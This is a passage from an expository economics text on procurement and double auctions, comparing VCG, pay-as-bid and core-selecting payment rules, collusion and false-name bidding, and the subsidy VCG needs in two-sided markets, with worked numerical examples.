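*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) describes the frugality ratio as overpayment compared with "first-price" payments. This benchmark represents one favourable outcome of a pay-as-bid auction, which may not be the outcome the buyer gets. A VCG ratio of 100 therefore does not imply that switching to pay-as-bid would reduce the buyer's payment to a hundredth.

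Karlin and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark isn't quite the price of the cheapest equilibrium. Even without capacity limits, there may be no pure equilibrium if sellers can bid any amount. Suppose two sellers have costs of 1 and 2, and the more expensive one wins ties. The cheaper seller wants to bid just below its rival, but it could always earn more by bidding slightly closer. The cheapest equilibrium may also have a different winning team than the benchmark assumes.

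The benchmark's three conditions can also allow more than one total price. In the example with bypasses, bids of 4, 1 and 4 satisfy them, as do bids of 2, 3 and 2, so the total could be 9 or 7. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2018), in *Frugality Ratios And Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Vertex Cover*, show that the highest and lowest totals differ by at most a factor of 2 for paths and are always equal for matroids. But when the buyer has to monitor every link of a network, the highest total divided by the lowest can be almost as large as the number of nodes.

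Kempe and colleagues use the highest total as their benchmark. It is often easier to calculate, and it avoids a strange property of the lowest total, which can rise when a new team enters the market.

Pay-as-bid can also settle at prices that violate the benchmark's conditions. In an example from Immorlica and colleagues, sellers A, B, C and D have costs of 1, 2, 2 and 6. A and D can each do the job alone, while B and C can only do it together. The benchmark is 4, the combined cost of B and C. (The paper misprints this cost as 2.)

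Suppose A bids just under 6 and the others bid 6. A wins and can gain almost nothing by raising its bid. Neither B nor C can win by lowering its own bid, because the buyer would still have to pay the other's bid of 6. D can't undercut A without losing money. This is an *approximate equilibrium*, in which no seller can gain more than a tiny amount, ε, by changing its bid alone. The buyer pays almost 6, compared with 4 under VCG. If D's cost were 600, the pay-as-bid price could be almost 600, while the buyer would still pay 4 under VCG.

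Even a matroid doesn't guarantee a low pay-as-bid price. The simplest matroid is a single job that any seller can do alone, and in the earlier example of such a job, uncapped bids allowed arbitrarily high equilibrium prices. *At What Cost?* shows that as the bids in such equilibria rise, differences in cost matter less, and every seller becomes about equally likely to win. If two sellers had costs of 1 and 99, the buyer would then hire the more expensive one almost half the time.

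### Stability against groups

In the four-seller example, neither B nor C can win by changing its bid alone. If both lowered their bids to just under 3, they would win together and each profit by almost 1. Immorlica and colleagues therefore study *strong approximate equilibria*, in which no group of sellers can change their bids so that every member gains at least ε. This condition rules out the price of almost 6 and lowers it to about 4.

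They prove that such an equilibrium always exists if the auction has a fixed rule for breaking ties. The losers bid their costs, and the winners raise their bids until the total is almost exactly the highest that the benchmark's conditions allow. With random tie-breaking, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, two sellers with zero costs who each win half the ties could always gain by doubling their bids together. With fixed tie-breaking, only one of them would win, and the definition doesn't let the winner pay the loser for cooperating.

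Immorlica and colleagues use this kind of stability to bound the price for a buyer who needs k separate paths. Let c(k) be the lowest total cost of k paths that share no link, and let n be the number of links in the network. In any strong approximate equilibrium with fixed tie-breaking, the buyer pays at most

k · [c(k + 1) − c(k)] + knε

The bracket is the extra cost of providing one more path. To see why it limits the price, take the cheapest set of k + 1 paths. The buyer could use any k of them, so on average, k of these paths can't cost less at the sellers' bids than the winning paths do. Let W be the buyer's bill. Let X be what the sellers in this larger set who didn't win are asking for, and Y what the winners outside the set are asking for. Then

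W ≤ k/(k + 1) · (W − Y + X), which simplifies to W ≤ k · (X − Y)

We can treat the losers as bidding within ε of their costs, since otherwise a group of them could undercut the winners at a profit. The winners bid at least their costs. Replacing both sets of bids with costs gives the bound.

In the example with bypasses, the cheapest single path costs 5, and the cheapest pair of separate paths costs 14. The buyer therefore pays at most 14 − 5 = 9, ignoring the small ε term, compared with 11 under VCG. For the 100-link path, the bound is about 1, compared with 100 under VCG. For identical units from single-unit sellers, the bound is k times the (k + 1)th lowest cost, which equals the VCG payment.

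Immorlica and colleagues also prove that under VCG the buyer always pays at least k · [c(k + 1) − c(k)]. So in these equilibria, the buyer can't pay noticeably more under pay-as-bid than under VCG. The winning team's production cost is also within nε of the lowest possible.

But it isn't clear how sellers would reach such an equilibrium, since B and C would have to notice that they could win together and agree on how to cut their bids. To avoid relying on such coordination, Immorlica and colleagues design a modified auction that occasionally buys a different path at random and pays small bonuses for lower bids. This makes it best for losing sellers to bid close to their costs even when they act alone. The auction needs a maximum bid, and the expected extra payments are small if the random purchases are rare enough and the bonuses small enough.

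The bound also depends on sellers knowing one another's costs. Immorlica and colleagues show this with two sellers who can only do a job together. Each seller's cost is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One rival can do the job alone for 1, and another for slightly more. In this setting, no rule with voluntary participation, truthful or not, can always hire the cheapest team and never pay more than the cost of the best separate alternative. If the two sellers' costs add up to 0.9, for example, the buyer can offer them only 0.1 above their costs, which is too little to stop both from exaggerating.

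## Can groups of bidders manipulate VCG, and what does protection cost?

Under VCG, a seller can't gain by bidding untruthfully on its own, but sellers who change their bids together can raise one another's payments. Even a group that would lose with truthful bids because its costs are too high can sometimes profit this way.

### Four bids of zero

In an example from Sessa and colleagues, a grid operator needs 800 megawatts of reserve power. One plant offers all of it for 40,000 Swiss francs (CHF) and another for 50,000 CHF. The cheaper plant wins, and VCG pays it 50,000 CHF. Then four more plants enter, each offering 200 megawatts for nothing, and displace the winner. If any one of them were missing, the operator would have to buy the 40,000 CHF block, so VCG pays each entrant 40,000 CHF. The total bill rises from 50,000 to 160,000 CHF, even though there are more sellers and lower bids.

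If the entrants really have no costs, nobody has cheated, and the operator overpays for the same reason as on the 100-link path. But suppose each has a cost of 15,000 CHF. Their honest bids would total 60,000 CHF and they would lose. If they all bid zero, they win and each makes a profit of 25,000 CHF. The operator pays more than three times as much as before, for power that costs 60,000 CHF to produce instead of 40,000.

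One plant can't do this alone, since the other three would still ask for 45,000 CHF in total. If two plants bid zero, the team wins, but VCG pays each of those two only 10,000 CHF, which is less than its cost. The scheme becomes profitable when three bid zero. Once all four bid zero, none can gain by breaking the agreement, because any winning bid earns a plant the same 40,000 CHF. In an ordinary cartel, members are tempted to undercut each other.

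A single company with a cost of 60,000 CHF could also pose as the four plants by registering under four names, which is called *false-name* or *shill* bidding. In *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, Day and Milgrom (2007) note that several of the largest companies in US spectrum auctions have had contracts with, or stakes in, more than one bidder in the same auction.

The buyer also has an incentive to manipulate the auction. If the operator found a pretext to disqualify one of the four entrants, it would buy the 40,000 CHF block at a VCG price of 50,000 CHF and save 110,000 CHF. Day and Milgrom call this the disqualification problem.

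These tricks depend on VCG paying a lot for a bid of zero, which pay-as-bid never does. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) show in *Revenue failures and collusion in combinatorial auctions and exchanges with VCG payments* that extra colluding bidders can make the outcome much worse under VCG but not under a first-price rule. This holds whether the auctioneer is buying, selling or running an exchange.

### The core

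An outcome is in the *core* if no group that includes the buyer could arrange a private deal that all its members prefer. The 160,000 CHF outcome is not in the core because, for example, the operator and the first plant would both rather trade with each other at 45,000 CHF.

Let J be the lowest cost of meeting the demand, and J₋ₖ the lowest cost without the sellers in some group K. An efficient outcome is in the core if no seller makes a loss and, for every group K of winners,

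total profit of K ≤ J₋ₖ − J

The right-hand side is the amount the group as a whole saves the buyer. If the group earned more than that, the buyer could drop the whole group and share the savings with the remaining sellers. For the four entrants, the right-hand side is 40,000 CHF at their bids, but VCG pays them four times as much.

If K contains only one seller, the right-hand side equals that seller's VCG profit. So VCG gives each seller the most it could earn in the core, and the VCG outcome is in the core only if all the winners can earn their maximum at the same time.

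The same inequality protects against false names. The buyer can't tell whether the winners in K are separate companies or one company using several names. If they are one company, its VCG profit under a single name would be J₋ₖ − J. Day and Milgrom therefore find that, among rules that choose the efficient outcome for the bids, exactly those that always stay in the core prevent a bidder from earning more than its VCG profit by bidding under several names.

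### When VCG is safe

Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods*, prove that VCG is in the core for every set of participating sellers if and only if a seller's contribution, and therefore its VCG profit, never rises when another seller joins the market. This is the submodularity condition from the discussion of package bids. Yokoo and colleagues had earlier identified a similar condition, concavity of the surplus over bidders, as sufficient to make bidding under false names unprofitable.

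If the sellers in K leave one at a time, each departure raises the cost by the departing seller's contribution. Under the condition, a seller's contribution does not fall as others leave, so each increase is at least that seller's contribution in the full market, which is its VCG profit. The total increase, J₋ₖ − J, is therefore at least the sum of the sellers' VCG profits, which is why the condition is sufficient. Conversely, if seller i's contribution rises when seller j joins, the two earn more under VCG than they save the buyer as a pair, which puts the outcome outside the core.

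For identical units, it is enough that each seller's marginal cost rises with the amount it supplies. When a new seller joins, the buyer takes no more from each existing seller than before and has more spare capacity available at any given price, so an existing seller's units are no harder to replace. Constant costs up to a capacity limit, as in the opening market, also satisfy the condition if the buyer can take part of a seller's capacity.

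With blocks, a seller's contribution can rise. A single 200-megawatt entrant contributes nothing if the only other offers are for 800 megawatts, but it becomes indispensable when three similar plants join. Sessa and colleagues rework the example by letting the first plant offer 200, 400, 600 or 800 megawatts for 8,000, 19,000, 30,000 or 40,000 CHF. The operator can now replace one entrant for 8,000 CHF, so the four receive 32,000 CHF in total. A company with a cost of 60,000 CHF would lose money by posing as all four. (The last 200 megawatts cost slightly less than the previous 200, which narrowly violates the paper's own condition, but the outcome is in the core anyway.)

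Offering smaller quantities doesn't help enough if they are disproportionately expensive. In another version, the first plant asks for 12,000, 25,000, 33,000 or 40,000 CHF, depending on the quantity. A single entrant would receive 7,000 CHF, but when all four enter, each receives 12,000 CHF. Their total of 48,000 CHF is again more than the 40,000 CHF the first plant would charge for the whole job.

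Sellers of different products can also make each other more valuable. Karaca and colleagues describe an operator that needs 100 megawatts each of two kinds of reserve, B and C. It can instead buy 100 megawatts of a third kind, A, which replaces both. One seller offers A for $500. The cheapest offers of B and C are $350 and $250, and the next cheapest are $400 each. The seller of A wins and receives $600. But if the cheapest sellers of B and C both bid zero, they win and receive $400 each, for a joint profit of $200.

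Limits on power lines can have the same effect, even when every plant's marginal cost rises with output. In a small network from the same paper, one generator supplies all the power and receives $260. Two losing generators, whose costs are $130 each, then bid zero and receive $140 each. Because of the line limits, free power from either of them is useless without power from the other.

### What the condition doesn't prevent

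A core outcome only prevents losing bidders from profiting by colluding and any bidder from profiting by using false names. Winners can still collude: the opening market satisfies the condition, but its three winners could gain by paying seller 4 to bid the price cap. Karaca and colleagues acknowledge that no payment rule can stop all the sellers from raising their bids together.

Such agreements can be easy to maintain. Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical units, and three bidders want one each, at values of 10, 9 and 4. Under VCG, the first two win and pay 4 each. If instead the first bids 10 and 9 for the two units and the second bids zero, the first wins both for a total of 4 and can hand one over. Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key show in *A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions* that when each bidder values extra units less and less, colluders can always divide their gains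 so that no subgroup would do better by leaving. This condition corresponds to rising marginal costs in auctions where the auctioneer buys, so winning bidders can form stable cartels in the same markets where VCG is safest from manipulation by losing bidders.

In path auctions, some groups have no stable way to divide the gains, which may discourage them from colluding. But sellers who together control every route can charge any price to a buyer with no spending limit.

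### Choosing payments from the core

If the VCG payments aren't in the core, the buyer can use a *core-selecting* rule instead. The buyer still accepts the cheapest combination of bids, but chooses payments that satisfy the core inequalities at those bids.

In an example from Karaca and colleagues, an operator needs 800 megawatts. Sellers 1 and 2 offer 400 megawatts each, at costs of $100 and $400, and seller 3 offers a block of 800 megawatts for $600. VCG pays the first two $200 and $500, a total of $700, although seller 3 would supply all 800 megawatts for $600. Payments in the core must cover the winners' bids and add up to at most $600.

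Karaca and colleagues recommend choosing the *highest* total payment in the core, here $600, and then the individual payments closest to VCG. The VCG payments total $100 more than this, so each winner gives up $50, and the two receive $150 and $450.

Paying as much as the core allows may seem strange for a buyer, but it gives sellers less reason to exaggerate. Day and Milgrom prove that under any core-selecting rule, the most a bidder can gain by misreporting is

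VCG profit − profit from an honest bid under the rule

Under a core-selecting rule, a bidder can't earn more than its VCG profit, because the others would then prefer a deal without it. It can earn that much by bidding its cost plus its VCG profit. Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets*, show that choosing the core payments with the highest total minimises the sum of bidders' gains from bidding this way. If the VCG outcome is in the core, the rule selects it and keeps VCG's truthfulness.

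For the three-seller example, honest bids give these results:

| Rule | Seller 1 receives | Seller 2 receives | Total | Each winner's largest gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | $100 | $400 | $500 | $100 |
| Core-selecting | $150 | $450 | $600 | $50 |
| VCG | $200 | $500 | $700 | $0 |

To get its extra $50 under the core-selecting rule, seller 1 has to bid $200. Together with seller 2's bid of $400, that uses up the whole $600, so the operator must pay seller 1 exactly its bid. The extra $50 comes out of seller 2's payment. If seller 1 bid $201, it would sell nothing. Karaca and Kamgarpour point out that finding the best bid requires knowing all the other bids, so the attempt is risky. But seller 1 also gains from smaller exaggerations. Until its bid reaches $200, each dollar it adds raises its payment by 50 cents, compared with a full dollar under pay-as-bid. If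 both winners bid their VCG payments, their bids would total $700, and seller 3 would win even though its cost is $100 higher than their combined cost.

Calculating the payments can also be difficult, because every group of winners adds an inequality. The operator can start from the VCG payments and add each winner's profit to its bid as a fixed charge. It then checks whether another combination of sellers has become cheaper. If so, it adds the corresponding inequality, recalculates the payments and checks again. This took Karaca and colleagues about 11 minutes on Swiss reserve data with 28 winners. They estimate that checking every group would have taken 68 years.

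Several countries, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, have used core-selecting rules to sell radio spectrum, as Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) report in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*. They also restate the known impossibility result that, when bidders' values are unrestricted, no core-selecting auction is truthful unless VCG is already in the core.

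Their new result is that prior information can sometimes remove this conflict. Suppose the operator in the three-seller example already knows that seller 1's cost is at most $150 and seller 2's is at most $450. It can pay each winner the lower of that limit and its VCG payment. The payments are then $150 and $450, which are in the core, and neither depends on the seller's own bid.

Without such information, a core-selecting rule guarantees only that the outcome is in the core according to the submitted bids. If sellers exaggerate their costs, the outcome may not be in the core at their real costs. Prasad and colleagues cite conflicting studies on how serious this is. Goeree and Lien find equilibria in which the outcome is further from the true core than under VCG, while Ausubel and Baranov find the opposite.

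### Pay-as-bid with VCG profits

Pay-as-bid is a core-selecting rule, since no group can offer the buyer a better deal than the cheapest set of bids. Uniform pricing is also core-selecting if some price balances supply and demand. As with the package bids described earlier, sellers can earn their VCG profits under pay-as-bid if the submodularity condition holds.

In the equilibrium that Anderson and colleagues construct, each winning seller offers its whole cost schedule plus a flat fee equal to its VCG profit. If the buyer dropped a group of sellers, it would save their fees, but its other costs would rise by J₋ₖ − J, which is at least as much. For a single seller the two amounts are equal, so the buyer would drop any seller that asked for slightly more. Instead of charging a flat fee, a seller can spread it over its first units, with a margin that shrinks as the buyer takes more.

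The buyer therefore pays the same as under truthful VCG, but the sellers must know one another's costs and the distribution of demand. The equilibrium also requires sellers who win nothing to bid their real costs, although they would lose nothing by bidding higher. Ties must go to the choice with the largest total profit for the buyer and sellers, and every choice that maximises this total must use the same set of sellers. The assumption about losing bids is especially important because it rules out the high prices that Immorlica and colleagues exclude with their strong approximate equilibria.

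Pay-as-bid gives the buyer less reason to cheat than VCG does. Under VCG, a buyer could reduce its payments by encouraging extra bids that it never intends to accept. Anderson and colleagues note that pay-as-bid doesn't create this incentive, since winners receive what they asked for.

If the condition fails, sellers can't all charge their VCG profits. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a buyer needs 10 units. Two sellers can supply 5 each at no cost. A third has falling marginal costs, so its first 5 units cost 37.5 but all 10 cost only 50. VCG would pay the first two sellers 37.5 each, or 75 in total. If they bid those amounts under pay-as-bid, the buyer would buy everything from the third seller for 50 instead. In equilibrium, the first two can ask for 25 each, or split the 50 in any other way as long as neither asks for more than 37.5.

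Day and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. They consider any core outcome in which no bidder could earn more without another earning less. If each bidder marks up its offers by its profit in that outcome, the bids form an equilibrium under *every* core-selecting rule, including pay-as-bid. When sellers know one another's costs well enough to coordinate on such an outcome, switching from pay-as-bid to a more elaborate core-selecting rule may not change what the buyer pays. The more elaborate rule has a clearer advantage when sellers know too little to calculate these mark-ups, because it leaves them less to gain from marking up their offers.

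## Why does VCG need a subsidy when buyers are strategic too?

In a procurement auction, the buyer pays the sellers whatever VCG awards them. In a double auction, the buyers also bid, and they will understate their private values if that lowers the price, so VCG has to reward honest bids on both sides. It does this by charging buyers a low price and paying sellers a high one, and the organiser has to cover the difference.

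Suppose three buyers want one unit each, at values of 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers can supply one unit each, at costs of 2, 4 and 7. Two trades are efficient, because a third would cost 7 and be worth 5. The total gain from the two trades is (10 + 8) − (2 + 4) = 12.

Under VCG, a buyer pays the loss its presence causes the others. If either winning buyer were absent, the buyer with a value of 5 would take its place, so each pays 5. A seller receives the gain its presence brings the others. If either winning seller were absent, the others would replace its unit at a cost of 7, so each receives 7. The organiser collects 10 and pays out 14, a deficit of 2 per trade.

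Babaioff and Nisan (2004), in *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain*, give the general rule for traders with one unit each. Sort the bids from high to low as B₁, B₂, … and the asks from low to high as S₁, S₂, …, and let l be the number of efficient trades. Then

- each winning buyer pays max(B_{l+1}, S_l)
- each winning seller receives min(S_{l+1}, B_l)

The second term in each formula applies when nobody can profitably replace the missing trader. If a buyer is absent and the next bid is below S_l, one fewer trade happens, and the others save the cost S_l.

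### Two ends of one price range

A *Walrasian price* is one at which supply equals demand. In descending order, the six values and costs are 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2. There are three units, and in the efficient outcome the traders with the three highest numbers hold them, so the seller with a cost of 7 keeps its unit. Any price between 5 and 7 leads to this outcome. The difference between the highest and lowest Walrasian prices, here 2, is the *Walrasian price gap*. VCG charges buyers the lowest Walrasian price, 5, and pays sellers the highest, 7.

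A single price inside the range would balance the budget, but the auction would no longer be truthful. If the organiser always chose the midpoint, the price at honest bids would be 6. The buyer with a value of 8 could then bid 5.50 and still win, which would shrink the range to between 5 and 5.50 and lower the price to 5.25.

As in procurement, a truthful rule must charge a winning buyer the lowest bid that would still have won, here 5, and pay a winning seller the highest ask that would still have won, here 7. Babaioff and Nisan conclude that every truthful and efficient rule under which losers pay nothing has the same deficit as VCG. Avoiding the subsidy means giving something up, such as the least valuable trade.

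*When Walras meets Vickrey* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2022) describes another way to run the same auction. The organiser uses the bids to decide who trades and to work out the range of Walrasian prices, then lets each trader choose a price from that range. Every buyer chooses 5 and every seller chooses 7. If each trader has at most one unit and wants at most one, honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

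### Larger traders get better prices

Now suppose one buyer wants two units, the first worth 10 and the second 8, and one seller can supply two units, the first at a cost of 2 and the second at 4. The buyer with a value of 5 and the seller with a cost of 7 are still separate traders. The efficient trades and the Walrasian prices are the same as before.

If the large buyer were absent, the only trade worth making would be the sale of the unit that costs 2 to the buyer who values it at 5. The others would gain a unit worth 5 and save a cost of 4, so the large buyer pays 9. If the large seller were absent, the others would have to produce one unit at a cost of 7 and go without another worth 8, so the large seller receives 15.

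| Traders behind the two efficient trades | Buyers pay | Sellers receive | Deficit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buyers, two sellers | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| One buyer, two sellers | 9 | 14 | 2.5 |
| Two buyers, one seller | 10 | 15 | 2.5 |
| One buyer, one seller | 9 | 15 | 3 |

Each merger gains the merging traders 1, which the organiser pays, although the merger creates no value. When Vickrey proposed the scheme, he warned that firms would have a reason to merge because larger firms would get better average prices than small ones. His main objection was the deficit. Because public funds are costly to raise, he doubted that running the full scheme could ever be justified. He also found that changes to reduce the cost seemed either to require outside information about the market price or to give traders a reason to misreport.

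Splitting the work among more traders can also raise the subsidy if they are links in a chain. In an example from Babaioff and Nisan, lemon pickers ask for 3, 6 and 7 per lemon, squeezers ask for 1, 3 and 6 to turn a lemon into a glass of lemonade, and consumers value a glass at 12, 11 and 7. Two glasses are efficient. VCG charges consumers 9 each and pays pickers 7 and squeezers 5, so the organiser loses 3 per glass. If three firms did both jobs, at combined costs of 4, 9 and 13, the two winners would receive 11 each and the organiser would lose 2 per glass. VCG pays each link as if the other links charged only their costs, as on the 100-link path.

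### Why the deficit is at least the price gap

The deficit per trade equaled the price gap when traders were small and exceeded it when they were large. Loertscher and Mezzetti (2019), in *The deficit on each trade in a Vickrey double auction*, prove that the deficit per trade is never smaller than this gap in a market for identical units, even when traders buy or sell several units and have a separate private value or cost for each.

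Let p be any Walrasian price, and suppose a buyer who bought q units leaves. The other traders can share those q units or produce fewer. None of them valued an extra unit at more than p, or would have saved more than p by producing one unit less, since otherwise they would already have traded differently at that price. The buyer's absence is therefore worth at most p · q to the others, and this is the most VCG can charge it. Since this holds for every Walrasian price, the buyer pays on average at most the lowest Walrasian price per unit. Similarly, a seller receives on average at least the highest Walrasian price per unit. In the market with large traders, the buyer's average price of 4.5 is below 5, and the seller's average of 7.5 is above 7.

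Delacrétaz and colleagues extend this to markets where the goods differ and traders may buy some while selling others. A trader's net revenue is the total price of what it sells minus the total price of what it buys. VCG pays each trader at least the highest net revenue it could get at any Walrasian prices, and exactly that amount if every trader owns at most one object and wants at most one.

In their example, Leon owns a rare book and William owns a stamp collection. Leon values the book at 5 and the stamps at 7, while William values the book at 3 and the stamps at 2. Neither has any use for a second object, so they should swap. William would pay up to 1 more for the book than for the stamps, so the best Leon could get at Walrasian prices is the stamps plus 1. Leon would pay up to 2 more for the stamps than for the book, so the best William could get is the book plus 2. VCG gives each of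 them his best outcome, paying 1 to Leon and 2 to William, for a deficit of 3.

That is also the whole gain from the swap, which raises the total value from 7 to 10. With two traders, VCG always gives each trader the entire gain from trade, so the organiser has to pay a subsidy equal to that gain.

The theorem requires that Walrasian prices exist. For identical units, they always do if each extra unit is worth no more to a trader than the last, but they may not if units are worth more together. Suppose three people each own one of three interchangeable shoes. A single shoe is worthless, a pair is worth 10, 8 and 5 to them respectively, and a third shoe adds nothing. The first person should get a pair. VCG charges that person 8, because the second person could otherwise have had a pair, and pays the other two nothing, so the organiser has a *surplus* of 8. No Walrasian price exists here, because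 one shoe is left over, so the price would have to be 0, and at that price everyone would want another shoe.

The deficit can also be zero when the same people might either buy or sell. Suppose three people own one unit each and want up to two, which they value at 9, 6 and 2 per unit respectively. The third sells to the first, and the second doesn't trade. The only Walrasian price is 6, at which the second person is equally happy to buy, sell or do nothing. Neither the first nor the third person can therefore affect the price, so VCG charges the first 6 and pays the third 6. Delacrétaz and colleagues note that this kind of exact match is unlikely when buyers and sellers are separate groups.

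### Does the deficit disappear in a large market?

More traders make the price gap smaller, but they also make more trades, and the organiser loses money on each one. Loertscher and Mezzetti find that as the number of traders grows, the total deficit is at least

Walrasian price / elasticity of excess supply

The elasticity measures how strongly the difference between supply and demand, relative to the amount traded, reacts to a change in price. If traders react strongly, many values and costs are close to the market price, so the gap between them is small. But the total deficit doesn't shrink to zero.

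We can calculate the expected deficit exactly in a simple case. Suppose there are n buyers and n sellers with one unit each, and every value and cost is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The Walrasian prices lie between the two middle numbers of the 2n values and costs, which are on average 1/(2n + 1) apart. On average, n/2 trades take place. The number of trades is independent of the size of the gap, so the expected deficit is the product of the two averages, n/(4n + 2). The expected gain from trade is n²/(4n + 2).

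| Buyers and sellers (n of each) | Average price gap | Expected deficit | Expected gain from trade | Deficit as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.238 | 2.38 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.249 | 24.9 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.250 | 249.9 | 0.1% |

The expected deficit approaches 1/4, which matches the bound above, since the price is about 1/2 and the elasticity is 2. Even with a million traders, the organiser loses on average less than a quarter of the most that a single unit could be worth, although the loss in any one auction can be much larger. The subsidy is a serious obstacle when few people trade, but it quickly becomes small compared to the gains from trade as the number of traders grows. It would be larger if some traders held many units, because the price gap is then only a lower bound on the loss per trade.

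### A weaker kind of truthfulness doesn't help

So far, we have required honest bidding to be best whatever the others do. An organiser might hope to save money by using a weaker, *Bayesian* requirement. Honesty then only has to be best on average, given the probabilities of the others' values and assuming that they are honest too.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that even this isn't enough. They consider one seller with one object and one buyer, who both care only about their expected gains. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are private and independent. Each could lie anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Then no rule can meet all of these conditions:

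- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each trader, knowing its own value or cost, expects not to lose by taking part.
- Honest reports form a Bayesian equilibrium.
- Nobody outside the trade provides a subsidy.

The proof is easiest to follow when the value v and the cost c are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value could pretend to have value v and earn the same profit, plus the difference in value each time it traded. To keep buyers honest, the expected profit must therefore rise with v at a rate equal to the probability of trading. Expected profit can't be negative at v = 0, so it is at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, a seller with cost c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which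 also averages 1/6. Together they need an average of 1/3, but efficient trade produces an average gain of only 1/6, so someone else has to provide the other 1/6.

This equals the expected VCG deficit in the first row of the table above. When the value and the cost have the same range, weakening the truthfulness requirement doesn't save the organiser any money on average.

For other distributions, let F(t) be the chance that the seller's cost is below t, and G(t) the chance that the buyer's value is below t. The smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is

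∫ F(t) · (1 − G(t)) dt

over the prices t between the buyer's lowest possible value and the seller's highest possible cost. The expression inside the integral is the probability that both would accept a price of t. The required subsidy is therefore the expected width of the range of prices acceptable to both, counting only prices that neither trader is certain to accept.

The theorem also covers rules that don't ask for honest reports. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both traders for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither trader would gain by lying to the mediator, so honest reports would produce the same outcome as the original game. Therefore, no form of haggling or pay-as-bid can meet the other three conditions.

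The conditions on the intervals matter. If the seller's cost is always below 4 and the buyer's value is always above 6, they can always trade at a fixed price of 5. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with gaps inside the intervals, where the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both agree is fully efficient in this case. But if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, no rule can be fully efficient without a subsidy.

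Who owns the goods also matters, as the example with three people who each owned one unit suggests. Economists are still working out when trade can be efficient and voluntary without a subsidy. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) examines this question for two people with two assets.

A designer can also drop voluntary participation. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found Bayesian rules that are efficient and need no subsidy. But under those rules, some traders expect to lose money and would rather stay away.

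The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem excludes more rules because it requires only weaker versions of truthfulness and participation, but it covers only two traders and depends on probabilities. The deficit theorems apply only to rules with dominant strategies, but they give a minimum loss for each individual set of values and costs, with any number of traders.

### When only the buyers have private information

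Suppose the organiser of the market with values 10, 8 and 5 already knew the sellers' costs. It could pay the two winning sellers their costs of 2 and 4 and charge the buyers 5 each, making 4 instead of losing 4. The deficit arises because the organiser must reward both the buyer and the seller in the same trade for reporting truthfully.

An ordinary one-sided sale doesn't have this problem, because VCG collects money from the bidders and the seller keeps it. But sometimes there is no seller, such as when partners who are splitting up decide which of them gets the company, or colleagues decide who uses a shared computer today. Any money that VCG collects then has to leave the group, which makes its members worse off.

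The partners can't share the VCG payment equally without giving some of them a reason to misreport their values. Suppose a single object goes to one of three partners with values of 10, 8 and 5, so the winner pays 8. If each partner received a third of the payment, the one with a value of 8 could bid 9.90 to increase its share. A refund preserves truthful bidding only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own bid.

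Guo (2010), in *Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design*, describes a simple rule of this kind, due to Bailey and Cavallo. With n bidders and one object, each bidder receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the *others*. In the example, the first two partners receive 5/3 each and the third receives 8/3, which returns 6 of the 8. The rule leaves at most 2/n of the payment undistributed. This happens when only the two highest bids are above zero, because the two highest bidders then receive no refund.

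Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, find the rule that returns the largest guaranteed share of the payments without ever running a deficit. The rule bases each bidder's refund on several of the other bids instead of one. With five bidders and one object, for example, each bidder receives 11/45 of the second-highest bid among the other four, minus 1/9 of the third-highest, plus 1/15 of the fourth-highest. With n bidders and one object, the undistributed share is at most (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1). This bound falls by about half with each extra bidder when n is large.

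| Bidders | Most left undistributed, simple rule | Most left undistributed, best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 40% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.004% |

The best rule for the worst case isn't always best on average. When values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Guo finds that the simple rule returns more on average with four to six bidders, while the worst-case rule returns more with eight or more.

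The same guarantees hold for several identical units if each bidder wants only one, although the guaranteed share is smaller for a given number of bidders. They also hold for bidders who want several units, as long as each extra unit is worth no more to them than the one before. Without that condition, Guo and Conitzer show that no rule can guarantee to return anything when there are two or more units.

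## What do pay-as-bid and subsidy-free rules achieve in a double auction?

In a pay-as-bid double auction, the organiser pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on, as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. The organiser keeps the difference between each matched bid and ask, so it never makes a loss.

In the earlier market, three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers have costs of 2, 4 and 7. We call the traders buyer 10, seller 2 and so on. If everyone bid honestly, the organiser would collect 18 and pay out 6, keeping the entire gain of 12. The traders would gain nothing, so they have a reason to bid differently.

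### Why the organiser's margin disappears

Suppose the traders know one another's values and costs. The buyers with values 10 and 8 both bid 6, the sellers with costs 2 and 4 both ask 6, and the remaining buyer and seller report their true value of 5 and cost of 7. Both efficient trades happen at a price of 6, and the organiser keeps nothing. A winning buyer that bid less would fall below every ask and lose its unit, and a winning seller that asked for more would lose its sale. The other two could only trade at a loss. The same argument gives an equilibrium at any price between 5 and 7.

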